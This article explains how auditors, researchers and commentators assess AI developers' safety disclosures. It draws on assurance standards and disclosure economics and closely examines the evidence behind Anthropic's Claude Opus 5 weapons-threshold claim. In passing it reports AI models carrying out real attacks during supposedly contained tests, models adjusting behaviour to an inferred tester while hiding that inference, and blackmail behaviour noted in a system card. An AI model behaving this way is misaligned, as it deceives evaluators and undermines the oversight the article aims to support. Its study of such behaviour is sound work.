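# How auditors, researchers and other intermediaries turn AI developers' disclosures into assurance

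## What developers disclose, and what a reader still cannot know

AI assurance is the work of giving people outside a company justified confidence in what the company claims about its AI systems. The claims come mostly from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which publish accounts of what their models can do, how they tested them, what could go wrong and which safeguards they have put in place. Regulators, insurers, customers and others act on those accounts, though few of them can tell from the text alone whether it is right. Intermediaries are people and organisations that test, interpret, summarise or rate the disclosures for these readers.

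### The documents

Four kinds of document carry most of what developers disclose about safety. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes all four.

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The company's own staff write it, and it appears on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, is dated July 24 and covers evaluations from before deployment. A card therefore omits whatever people discover about the model after release. The developer also largely decides how much detail to include. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, compared several early examples in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta had broken down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, then gave only a vague line about the data for LLaMA 2, while OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's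 size, hardware or training method. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. Developers can also condense the results of outside tests. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives one sentence to testing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and describes the findings as consistent with its own assessment.

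A *risk report* is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and expects to issue one every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally receive it after that. A risk report can cover models that have no system card. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) recounts that the August 2026 edition revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The gaps in a risk report come from redaction and timing. Anthropic guarantees completeness only up to a coverage date, which may be thirty days before publication.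 The August report came out on the 14th with a coverage date of July 15, so it did not have to cover Opus 5, which was released in between.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Executives propose changes, the board approves them, and the company has revised the text eight times since September 2023. A framework contains no evidence about any particular model, and it may not specify how to test whether a model has reached its thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide this, and it asks for a strong argument instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company both promises a good argument and decides what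 counts as one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that the goals in the safety roadmap accompanying the policy are not hard commitments.

An *incident report* describes a case in which a person misused a model or a model misbehaved. The developer writes it after finding the problem, so incidents nobody found are missing. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had carried out real attacks during security tests that were meant to be contained. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress stressed in a follow-up letter that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Reports on misuse are also limited by how cases are selected. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026)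 covers nine months of disrupted activity, from fraud to weapons development, but the company warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to work out how common misuse is.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People use *evaluation*, *verification* and *audit* loosely, and a developer gains if a reader mistakes one for another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, if a developer evaluates a model by asking it five hundred virology questions, verification would include checking that the developer really tested the model it released and got the score it published. In an audit, an independent party does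 both, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that full audits of this kind did not yet exist for the most advanced AI, though they counted one METR review among the first at the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose.

*Assurance* is the confidence a user gains from such work. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), is the accountants' international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. Under it, a practitioner must gather enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, and that conclusion must raise the confidence of intended users other than the responsible party. Applied to AI, the responsible party is the developer, the practitioner is the outside reviewer, and the intended users are whoever will rely on the result. The practitioner also needs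 criteria to judge against, such as a threshold in a safety framework.

Two details of the standard matter a good deal for AI. First, a misstatement can be unintentional, and it can be an omission. Second, consulting does not count as assurance, so an expert who helps a developer improve its draft, however well, has not given anyone else assurance.

Accountants offer assurance at two strengths. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English chartered accountants' institute, gives the wording of each:

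- **Reasonable assurance.** The practitioner does enough work to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, never to zero, and then states a positive opinion: "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated".
- **Limited assurance.** The practitioner runs fewer or different tests, or uses smaller samples, and states only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

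The negative form is easy to over-read, because a practitioner who does little checking is likely to find little. The standard requires limited assurance to be meaningful, that is, to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", but the level can be anywhere from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need the description of the work, as well as the label, to judge how much assurance they are getting.

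ICAEW's own comparison shows that the strength of a limited assurance review depends on its subject. An auditor can review a listed company's half-year accounts mainly by questioning managers and comparing figures, because the same auditor has examined last year's books and knows the company's controls. A reviewer has far less to rely on when checking a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet. A developer's tests for dangerous capabilities seem closer to the carbon footprint, because the measures are new, the developer often designed them, and there is no double-entry ledger to reconcile them with. Limited assurance on a risk report would therefore probably justify less confidence than limited assurance on half-year accounts.

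### From a claim to a decision

In assurance, a developer makes a claim and offers evidence for it. Someone independent checks the claim against the evidence and forms an opinion, and a user makes a decision based partly on that opinion. A reader who has only the developer's text sees the claim and whatever part of the evidence the developer chose to publish.

Suppose a developer claims that its model "gives no meaningful help with making a chemical weapon." The system card supports this with one sentence of evidence: volunteers who used the model did not do significantly better on a planning task than volunteers with only a search engine. The claim could be wrong in at least three ways.

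The trial may be too small to detect a real effect. Suppose five of twenty volunteers succeeded with the model and two of twenty succeeded without it. The success rate more than doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in ten. A trial of this size cannot distinguish a harmless model from a rather helpful one, and a reader who sees only "no significant difference" cannot recover the numbers.

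The developer may also have misreported the result, possibly without intending to deceive anyone. Perhaps eight volunteers succeeded with the model, but someone excluded three of them for breaking the rules, with or without good reason. Or perhaps the team tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company released.

Or the test was adequate and the report accurate, but the claim does not follow from the results. The volunteers were undergraduates writing a plan in an afternoon, while the claim covers anyone, including a trained chemist with a laboratory and six months. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the settings of the test.

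The sentence in the card would read the same whether the test was weak, the result was misreported, the inference was unsound or the claim was true. A specialist who sees the full test protocol can spot a weak test. Misreporting usually comes to light only when someone compares the text with the underlying records. An unsound inference is the only one of the three faults that a careful outsider can sometimes catch from the card alone, provided the developer has described the test in enough detail.

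Real claims are harder to assess than the invented one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its decision on a weapons threshold as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is candid, but readers cannot tell from it how much the doubt should count against the decision.

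Sometimes a developer does not know that its own claim is wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run for eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. No reader of the February report could have found the gap, and an expert with an unredacted copy would probably have missed it too, because finding it required checking whether the filters were running.

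### Who has to decide

The users at the end of the chain face different decisions, and they do not all need the same degree of confidence.

A **regulator** must decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate, whether to investigate, and whether the rules need changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies have the power to verify it. An **insurer** must decide whether to cover AI-related harm and at what price, which requires standardised, quantifiable data. Some insurers exclude such harm altogether. A **corporate customer** must decide whether to build on a model and for which tasks. It must also consider that, in a later lawsuit, a court may ask whether relying on the developer's word was reasonable care.

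The developer's **board** also uses these disclosures. Anthropic's directors receive each risk report along with the internal criticism of it. They must approve it themselves when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small. **Journalists** choose which findings to emphasize. Most coverage of the August report led with the raised misalignment rating, but The Next Web led with the missing filters. Members of the **public** decide whether to use a product and what to ask of their representatives, usually from someone else's summary.

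### Why publication alone leaves a gap

It helps when developers publish more, but readers still cannot tell from the published text whether something worse has been left out. Mowshowitz began as a sceptic of Anthropic's risk reports and changed his mind because the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, from his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, he approved only on the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

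Some omissions are legitimate. A precise account of how a filter recognises questions about weapons would help people evade it, and details of a training method are valuable to rivals. Anthropic's policy allows redaction for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, among other reasons. The company also anticipates that redactions may leave the public unable to judge a report. Its policy defines a "significantly redacted" report as one whose public readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

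A reviewer can learn more than a reader of the public version. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from that version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers may well have mattered more than the passages. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. He said that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none.

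Even a complete document needs expert reading. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that leading models adapt their behaviour to who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed AI-company employees tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had identified the user, but newer ones no longer do. A lay reader of a test result is unlikely to consider whether it depended on who the model inferred was testing it.

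### The intermediaries

Several kinds of intermediary try to supply the missing access and expertise, and Krywko notes that they have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

The best known are small **independent evaluators**, mostly non-profits: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes their main role so far as assessing capabilities and risks and flagging bad behaviour. **Government institutes**, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

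**Commercial evaluators and accountancy firms** bring experience of assurance from other fields. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor, already sells accredited AI assurance, an interest disclosed in its chief executive's article on outside auditing (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). PwC and EY both supported standardised reporting when NTIA consulted on AI accountability. **Academics** study whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, and some also audit companies. **Makers of ratings** condense the practices of several developers into grades that buyers can compare.

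**Commentators** read the documents for everyone else. Mowshowitz's post on the August report is about 12,000 words long. Another post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, restates one part of the report's argument in its author's own terms. Commentators generally work from the public text, so they can catch an unsound inference or an unannounced change since the last edition, but they don't have the records they would need to catch a misreported result.

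## Finding the claims that matter in a long disclosure

Most people who rely on a system card never read all of it, and the specialists who do read it have to choose where to spend their time. Both need a way to find the few passages that the developer's conclusion depends on.

### How long the documents are

Anthropic's system cards have grown several times over since early 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted in May 2025 that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for Opus 4.7, from April 2026, has 232 pages. The contents list of the Opus 5 card, from July 2026, goes up to page 193.

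The reading times below are estimates that assume 300 words a page, since charts and tables take up much of the space. The faster speed, 240 words a minute, is about right for an adult reading ordinary prose. The slower one, 100 words a minute, allows time to work through tables and follow references.

| System card | Date | Pages | Hours at 240 words a minute | Hours at 100 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
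| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | just over 40 | about 1 | about 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 193 | 4 | 9.7 |

Someone who follows the whole industry has more to read. If five developers each published one 200-page document in a quarter, reading them all would take about 21 hours at the faster speed and 50 at the slower.

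The Opus 5 card is shorter than the Opus 4.7 card, but that doesn't make it easier to assess. Its section on catastrophic risks has 23 pages, compared with 35 in the earlier card, probably in part because Anthropic did less testing. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on chemical and biological risks for Opus 5. Readers also need material from outside the section, which cites at least six other Anthropic documents, some of them for the description of a test or the method behind a judgment.

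But few readers need all 193 pages. Anthropic devotes 43 of them to general capabilities and 29 to the model's welfare. A reader concerned with catastrophic risk can read the section on it in a little over an hour, even at the slower speed, and then follow its references.

### How more disclosure can inform less

Longer documents can leave readers worse informed if readers run out of attention, if they cannot compare one document with another, or if the discloser deliberately makes the document hard to read.

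Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the best-known argument about readers' attention. They say that laws requiring disclosure have failed almost everywhere. Ben-Shahar's (2014) summary of their book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes overload, where a single document contains too much, from accumulation, where people face too many documents. His example of accumulation is the American mortgage. A federal agency redesigned one disclosure form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests, but it is only one of at least fifty forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages, that borrowers receive at closing.

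Ben-Shahar concludes that lawmakers should mostly give up on mandated disclosure, and other scholars think he goes too far. Ryan Bubb, who reviewed the book in *TMI?*, wanted researchers to test which disclosures work, without a presumption either way. In The Regulatory Review's 2015 symposium on the book, *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?*, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin doubted that the documented failures justify dismissing the whole policy. Lauren Willis, another contributor, blamed weak regulation of what firms may do and called disclosure a "fig leaf".

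Much of this debate concerns consumers, who buy a house a few times in their lives and have no training in the forms. Overload is a smaller problem for regulators and insurers, who read disclosures as part of their job and can spend ten hours on an important document. Accumulation still affects them, because nobody can spend ten hours on every document from every developer.

Required documents also tend to fill up with text of little use. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined the mandatory annual reports, known as 10-Ks, of 10,452 US firms from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The text also became more repetitive and harder to read, with more stock phrases and fewer specific names and figures. The researchers used a statistical method that infers topics from words that occur together. Of the 150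 topics, three accounted for virtually all the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New reporting requirements had been introduced for each of them. Firms to which a requirement barely applied often responded with especially generic text.

The same could happen to system cards as governments add requirements. Dyer and colleagues caution, though, that their measures may not capture what matters to sophisticated users, who can quickly skip stock paragraphs. Gregory Miller (2017), in a published discussion of the study, adds that its approach is too broad to support strong conclusions on any single finding.

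Changes in a company's text are harder to spot than changes in its numbers, because a company prints last year's sales next to this year's but doesn't reprint last year's description of its risks. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, tested whether investors notice when the text changes. They took the annual and quarterly reports of US companies from 1995 to 2014 and scored how closely each one matched the same company's report from a year earlier. A portfolio that bought shares in companies whose text had barely changed and bet against those whose text had changed most would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what standard risk factors explain. When they looked only at changes in the section on the company's risks, the figure rose to 1.88 points.

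Share prices did not move until months after the reports came out, when the underlying news became public. The medical company Baxter, for example, had warned in one report of possible "additional charges" for an infusion pump. A year later it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move for two months. Then newspapers reported a crackdown by regulators and a recall of the pump, and the shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

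This result applies to expert readers better than the mortgage research does, because the investors who set share prices include professionals with a great deal of money at stake. Cohen and colleagues also found some evidence of a remedy. Using download records from the US securities regulator, they found that the effect was weaker for reports where many readers had also downloaded the previous year's edition. It was also weaker where the company itself pointed out a change with a phrase such as "compared to last year".

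AI disclosures are harder to compare than company reports, which at least have fixed headings. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, and even a single developer's figures may not be directly comparable across its cards. For example, Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an overall capability score and recalculates every model's score whenever it adds new models. A model's score in the Opus 5 card therefore doesn't exactly match its score in an earlier card, although Anthropic notes that the shifts are well within the margin of error.

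**Deliberate complexity** is hard to study in real documents, because an outsider can't tell whether a text is complicated by choice or by necessity. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) avoided this problem by using a laboratory game in which all complexity was a choice. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and a receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the secret number was. Senders could not lie, but they could present the number either as a single figure or as a string of up to twenty positive and negative figures that added up to it.

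In theory, no sender should gain from using a long string. A sender with a 10 will show it plainly, so a receiver who sees a long string knows that the number is at most 9. A sender with a 9 then has a reason to show it plainly too, and so on down the scale until only senders with a 1 have no reason to do so.

The 294 participants, who each played thirty rounds, did not behave this way. Senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 used strings of fifteen or more figures over 72% of the time. Senders with a 9 or 10 used five figures or fewer at about the same rate. The tactic worked because receivers guessed too high when the report was complex, and they kept doing so even though they learned the true number after every round.

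Part of the reason is overconfidence, which is a risk for anyone who reads disclosures for a living. When Jin and colleagues asked participants afterwards what number usually lay behind the longest strings, the average answer was 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so participants were, if anything, too suspicious. Yet during the game, their average guess for such reports had been 4.2. Only about 13% were naive, meaning they overestimated the numbers behind complex reports, while 34% overestimated how well they had done on an arithmetic test. These overconfident people trust their own sum more than they should, even when they know that a long string usually means a low number.

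The participants were 25 or younger and had one minute per guess, so an expert with a week to read should make fewer errors of this kind. But Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which overconfidence increased with the difficulty of the task, and reading a system card is much harder than adding twenty numbers. Vague wording seems to have a similar effect. In the experiment in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders profited from vagueness by fooling receivers who did not think about the sender's motives.

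A disclosure's length is a poor warning sign, because some material, such as the biology in a system card, would be complicated whoever wrote it. Problems in specific passages are a better sign, such as a conclusion whose supporting evidence is much harder to find or follow than the evidence around it.

### A reading procedure

The research suggests reading selectively, comparing editions and distrusting one's first impression of a difficult passage. The following order keeps the work manageable.

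1. Start from the decision. Write down what has to be decided and what finding would change the answer. A company choosing a coding assistant can skip most of the virology, but a biosecurity official can't.
2. List the developer's top-level risk claims that bear on the decision, in the developer's exact words. "We treat the model as having this capability" and "the model does not cross the threshold" are different claims and need different evidence.
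3. Trace each claim to its threshold and to its *decisive evidence*, meaning the evidence without which the conclusion would no longer follow. One way to find it is to cross out each piece of evidence in turn and ask whether the developer could still reach the same conclusion.
4. Compare those passages with the previous edition, wording as well as scores.
5. Note any test that the developer has dropped, ran on an earlier version of the model, or describes without numbers.
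6. Write down the questions that only someone with private access could answer.

Readers who trace the evidence for a claim before comparing editions need to compare only the three or four passages that support it. That takes an hour or so, while comparing two 200-page cards in full might take days.

### An example: Claude Opus 5 and novel weapons

Suppose a government adviser on biosecurity has to say whether Opus 5 needs stronger safeguards than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic makes four main claims about catastrophic risk. It puts the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low". It says the model has not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and has safeguards in place for that. It has also determined that Opus 5 "does not cross the CB-2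 threshold", which concerns novel weapons. The adviser's answer depends mostly on this last claim.

Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, all the way from designing a weapon to deploying it. The definition does not include a test score.

The card contains two automated tests for this threshold, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first test, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for further sequences and designs new sequences. Dyno had already given this task to 57 skilled people, and Opus 5's average result beat at least three-quarters of them. In the second, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. On both tests, Opus 5 roughly equalled or beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's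 strongest model in this field.

Leaving out these tests does not weaken Anthropic's conclusion. If anything, they count against it, since Opus 5 did so well. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is weaker overall than Mythos 5 despite these scores, and that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker and on the earlier verdict on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reached with some doubt.

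The main evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 is an experiment described in two paragraphs on pages 26 and 27. Anthropic asked each model to plan a protein-design project on its own, with 24 hours and a budget of $10,000. Each was supposed to design thirty proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all thirty designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. One run produced seventeen unranked designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. The other delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

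Three runs are very few. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Two failures also don't show that a model can't do the task. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten will fail twice in a row about half the time, and an attacker could try again.

A longer variant of the RNA task, where each model received eight earlier attempts to learn from, gives some further support. Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. Anthropic also saw Opus 5 lose hours to unnecessary checking in several other cases. It reasonably argues for looking beyond the scores, because short tests with clear answers may miss what matters in real research. But it admits that such tests may also miss the risk from broader improvements in a model, so their limits give no particular reason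 for reassurance.

The experiment also fits the threshold poorly, because CB-2 concerns a skilled team using the model and the experiment tested the model working alone. A biologist who saw the model spend hours checking the same result could tell it to move on. The weakness that Anthropic found might therefore matter a great deal when the model is unsupervised but very little when such a team uses it.

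A reader who compares the card with earlier ones will find that Anthropic changed the scores it reports for the RNA task. It used to report two and now reports four, because the new ones better separate its recent models. Anthropic explains the change and keeps its benchmarks on the old scores, so the reader can still follow the trend.

The missing tests matter more. Anthropic did not ask outside experts to probe Opus 5 for weapons knowledge, ran no trials of whether the model helps people, and did no dedicated testing on chemical weapons, although CB-2 covers them. Anthropic says it ran only automated tests because Opus 5 does not go beyond Mythos 5, and it cites the conclusions of the same section as support. Those conclusions rest largely on the three-run experiment. Anthropic thus used the judgment that Opus 5 is weaker to justify skipping the tests that could best have checked that judgment.

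Other parts of the card have similar gaps. Anthropic dropped the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym because the best models now score close to the maximum. It ran its tests of AI research ability on an earlier version of Opus 5, which it considers representative of the final one. It also publishes little of its internal data on how much AI speeds up its own research, citing competition. These may all be sensible decisions, but the adviser should note any that affect the claim in question.

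The adviser is left with questions that only Anthropic's staff and records can answer:

- How many runs did the "small series of experiments" include, and did any of them turn out differently?
- Has anyone repeated the protein project with the released version of Opus 5?
- How does Opus 5 perform when a biologist supervises it?
- Would the designs that Mythos 5 delivered actually work?
- Did Anthropic decide to skip the human trials before or after it saw the protein results?

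Anthropic's broader claim may well be true, but the card supports only the finding that Opus 5 got stuck more often than Mythos 5 in a handful of long, unsupervised tasks. The adviser could reasonably report that the case for leaving the safeguards unchanged depends on little evidence, and ask for the protein project to be repeated with a human in charge, which would cost far less than a full trial.

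### Specialists as readers

Defenders of long disclosures can argue that they are meant for specialists, who read them and pass on what matters, much as financial analysts do with company reports. Ben-Shahar disagrees because he thinks good intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work. That may be true of a mortgage broker, who can get interest rates from the lender, but it is much less true in AI, where an outside commentator can't learn about a developer's internal experiment unless the developer discloses it.

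The Opus 5 card is good evidence for the defenders. Its executive summary gives Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons without mentioning the protein experiment. If Anthropic had published only the summary, no outsider could have seen how few runs the comparison rested on. In research on company reports, Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, likewise observe that managers sometimes use complexity to hide things and sometimes to communicate more. They also find that complexity does not simply rise or fall with a firm's performance, so a reader can't take it as a direct sign of bad news.

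But specialists do not necessarily pass on the claims that a particular user needs. Willison's post on the Opus 4 card is a lively and accurate guide for software developers. He quotes generously from the passages on blackmail and on two copies of the model drifting into spiritual poetry, but quotes only one sentence about the biological weapons results. He also noticed that Anthropic does not publish the results of the nuclear tests that a government agency runs on its models. An insurer who relied only on his post would learn much less about weapons risks than about blackmail.

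Developers could help both groups of readers without cutting anything. A summary could list each conclusion with the page where the decisive evidence appears and the number of runs or participants behind it. A list of changes since the last edition would also help, given what Cohen and colleagues found about explicit comparisons. Anthropic's latest risk report partly does this, with a short passage on how Opus 5 changes the analysis.

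### Language models as readers

Readers can also give the document to a language model. Current models can process a whole system card at once, and they can quickly do the searching and comparing that make up much of the procedure above. A model can list every sentence in which the developer states that a threshold has or has not been crossed. It can match passages in two editions even when the headings have changed, and pick out tests that appear only in the older one. It can also collect remarks such as "early snapshot" or "only partially published" from two hundred pages in a few minutes. Simpler software can flag changed wording; one of the measures Cohen and colleagues used was little more than a word processor's "track changes" function.

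Models are less dependable at judging which evidence is decisive. A summary tends to follow the emphasis of its source, so a model asked to summarise the Opus 5 card might well repeat that Opus 5 is below the CB-2 threshold and leave out the three runs. Narrower questions help, such as "What evidence shows that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, and how many runs was it based on?" But a reader has to understand the argument to know to ask this.

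Models also make errors. In its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A reader can guard against invented findings by asking the model for the exact words and page number behind each finding, then looking them up. Omissions are harder to catch, because there is no quotation to check when a model reports that it found nothing. The reader should search for the key terms by hand before accepting such an answer, and can first test the model on a card whose weak points are already known. If it misses the protein experiment in the Opus 5 card, it will probably miss similar things elsewhere.

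The choice of model matters too. The Opus 5 card has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", in which Anthropic's own model comments on the company's work. That could turn up real mistakes, but a user who wants an independent reading would do better with a model from another developer. Any model they choose will have only the published text, so it can help draft questions for someone with private access, but it can't show whether Anthropic ran a fourth experiment and left it out.

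## Allowing for the interests of a developer with competitors

A developer competes for customers, staff and investors, so it has reasons to leave things out of its disclosures, and readers must interpret the omissions. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for salesmen and listed companies, and many of their findings apply to AI.

### Why silence should count against a developer

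Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that a seller who cannot lie often does best to reveal everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about his product but cannot misreport it, for example because of truth-in-advertising laws. A sensible buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is very unfavourable. Knowing this, the salesman conceals nothing.

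Economists call this *unravelling*, and the same reasoning should have made long strings useless in the laboratory game with secret numbers. Suppose that the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and that each developer knows its own model's score. If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so developers with higher scores would publish. The rest would then average 0.25, so the better half of them would publish too, and so on until almost nobody was silent.

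Milgrom's argument requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the reader can tell when the seller is withholding something. In AI, neither usually holds.

### Why silence is often ambiguous

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. The cost could be the expense of producing the evidence or the harm done when a rival uses it. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version in which the cost, *c*, is the same whatever the news.

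Let *T* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. If it publishes, it ends up with *T* − *c*. If it keeps quiet, readers give it the average score of all silent developers, which is *T*/2 because their scores are spread evenly between 0 and *T*. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, the 20% of developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. With a cost of 0.3, 60% stay silent, including some whose models are safer than average. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

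Ronald Dye looked at a different obstacle in 1985. In his model disclosure is free, but a developer holds evidence only with probability *p*, and a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Silent developers are then a mixture. Some have nothing to show, and their models are average. Others are hiding scores below *T*. A developer with a score of exactly *T* is indifferent when readers' estimate for the whole silent group is also *T*:

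*T* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *T* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

The solution is *T* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). (Smith's slides use *p* for the chance of having no evidence, so the formula looks different there.) If half of developers hold evidence, those who do will hide any score below 0.41. If 90% do, they will hide only scores below 0.24.

| Chance of holding evidence | Scores hidden | Developers hiding a score | Silent developers who are hiding one |
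|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

A government can raise *p* by requiring developers to run certain tests. The table shows that raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 helps, because developers with middling scores start to publish and readers can be much more suspicious of those who don't. The share of developers hiding a score barely changes, though, because more of them now have a score to hide. Hiding becomes rare only when nearly every developer has run the test.

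A confidential reviewer can lower the disclosure cost, *c*. If a developer can show its evidence to a reviewer who will publish only a conclusion, it can prove that its model is safe without revealing a training method to its rivals. In Verrecchia's model, cutting *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 would lead another two-fifths of all developers to disclose. But the reviewer can remove only the part of the cost that comes from revealing secrets, so a developer with a bad result will still suffer when the reviewer publishes a bad conclusion.

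Readers can apply the same reasoning to a particular gap in a system card. If a developer has run a test on its last three models and the card for the fourth doesn't mention it, the developer probably has a result or chose not to get one. Publishing the score would reveal little to a rival, so the omission is suspicious. If the card leaves out the composition of the training data, the developer certainly has the information, but it is so valuable to competitors that both good and bad developers would withhold it.

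Neither model should be taken literally. Smith points out that company managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. One reason is that the models assume managers care only about the current share price, when they also worry about lawsuits and may want a reputation for being frank.

### What rivalry changes

Competition raises the value of some secrets more than others. According to Smith, it matters whether good news for the firm is also good news for its rivals. Rivals gain little from learning that a developer's filter stops nearly all requests for help with weapons, but learning that a new training method doubled its model's performance shows them where to invest. Competition therefore gives a developer better grounds for withholding how its model works than how well its safeguards work.

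Competition also puts frank developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have each had five serious incidents. One searches its records thoroughly and reports three, while the other hardly looks and reports none. A reader who counts incidents will rank the more careful developer second, and both companies will learn that searching and reporting count against them. Anyone who criticises a developer for something it disclosed should therefore say whether its rivals have looked for the same problem.

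Alarming results can be good for business. A model that finds software flaws worries regulators but may impress customers who need flaws found. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the news was a real worry or marketing. According to *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), uncertainty about what the audience wants to hear is a further reason to keep quiet.

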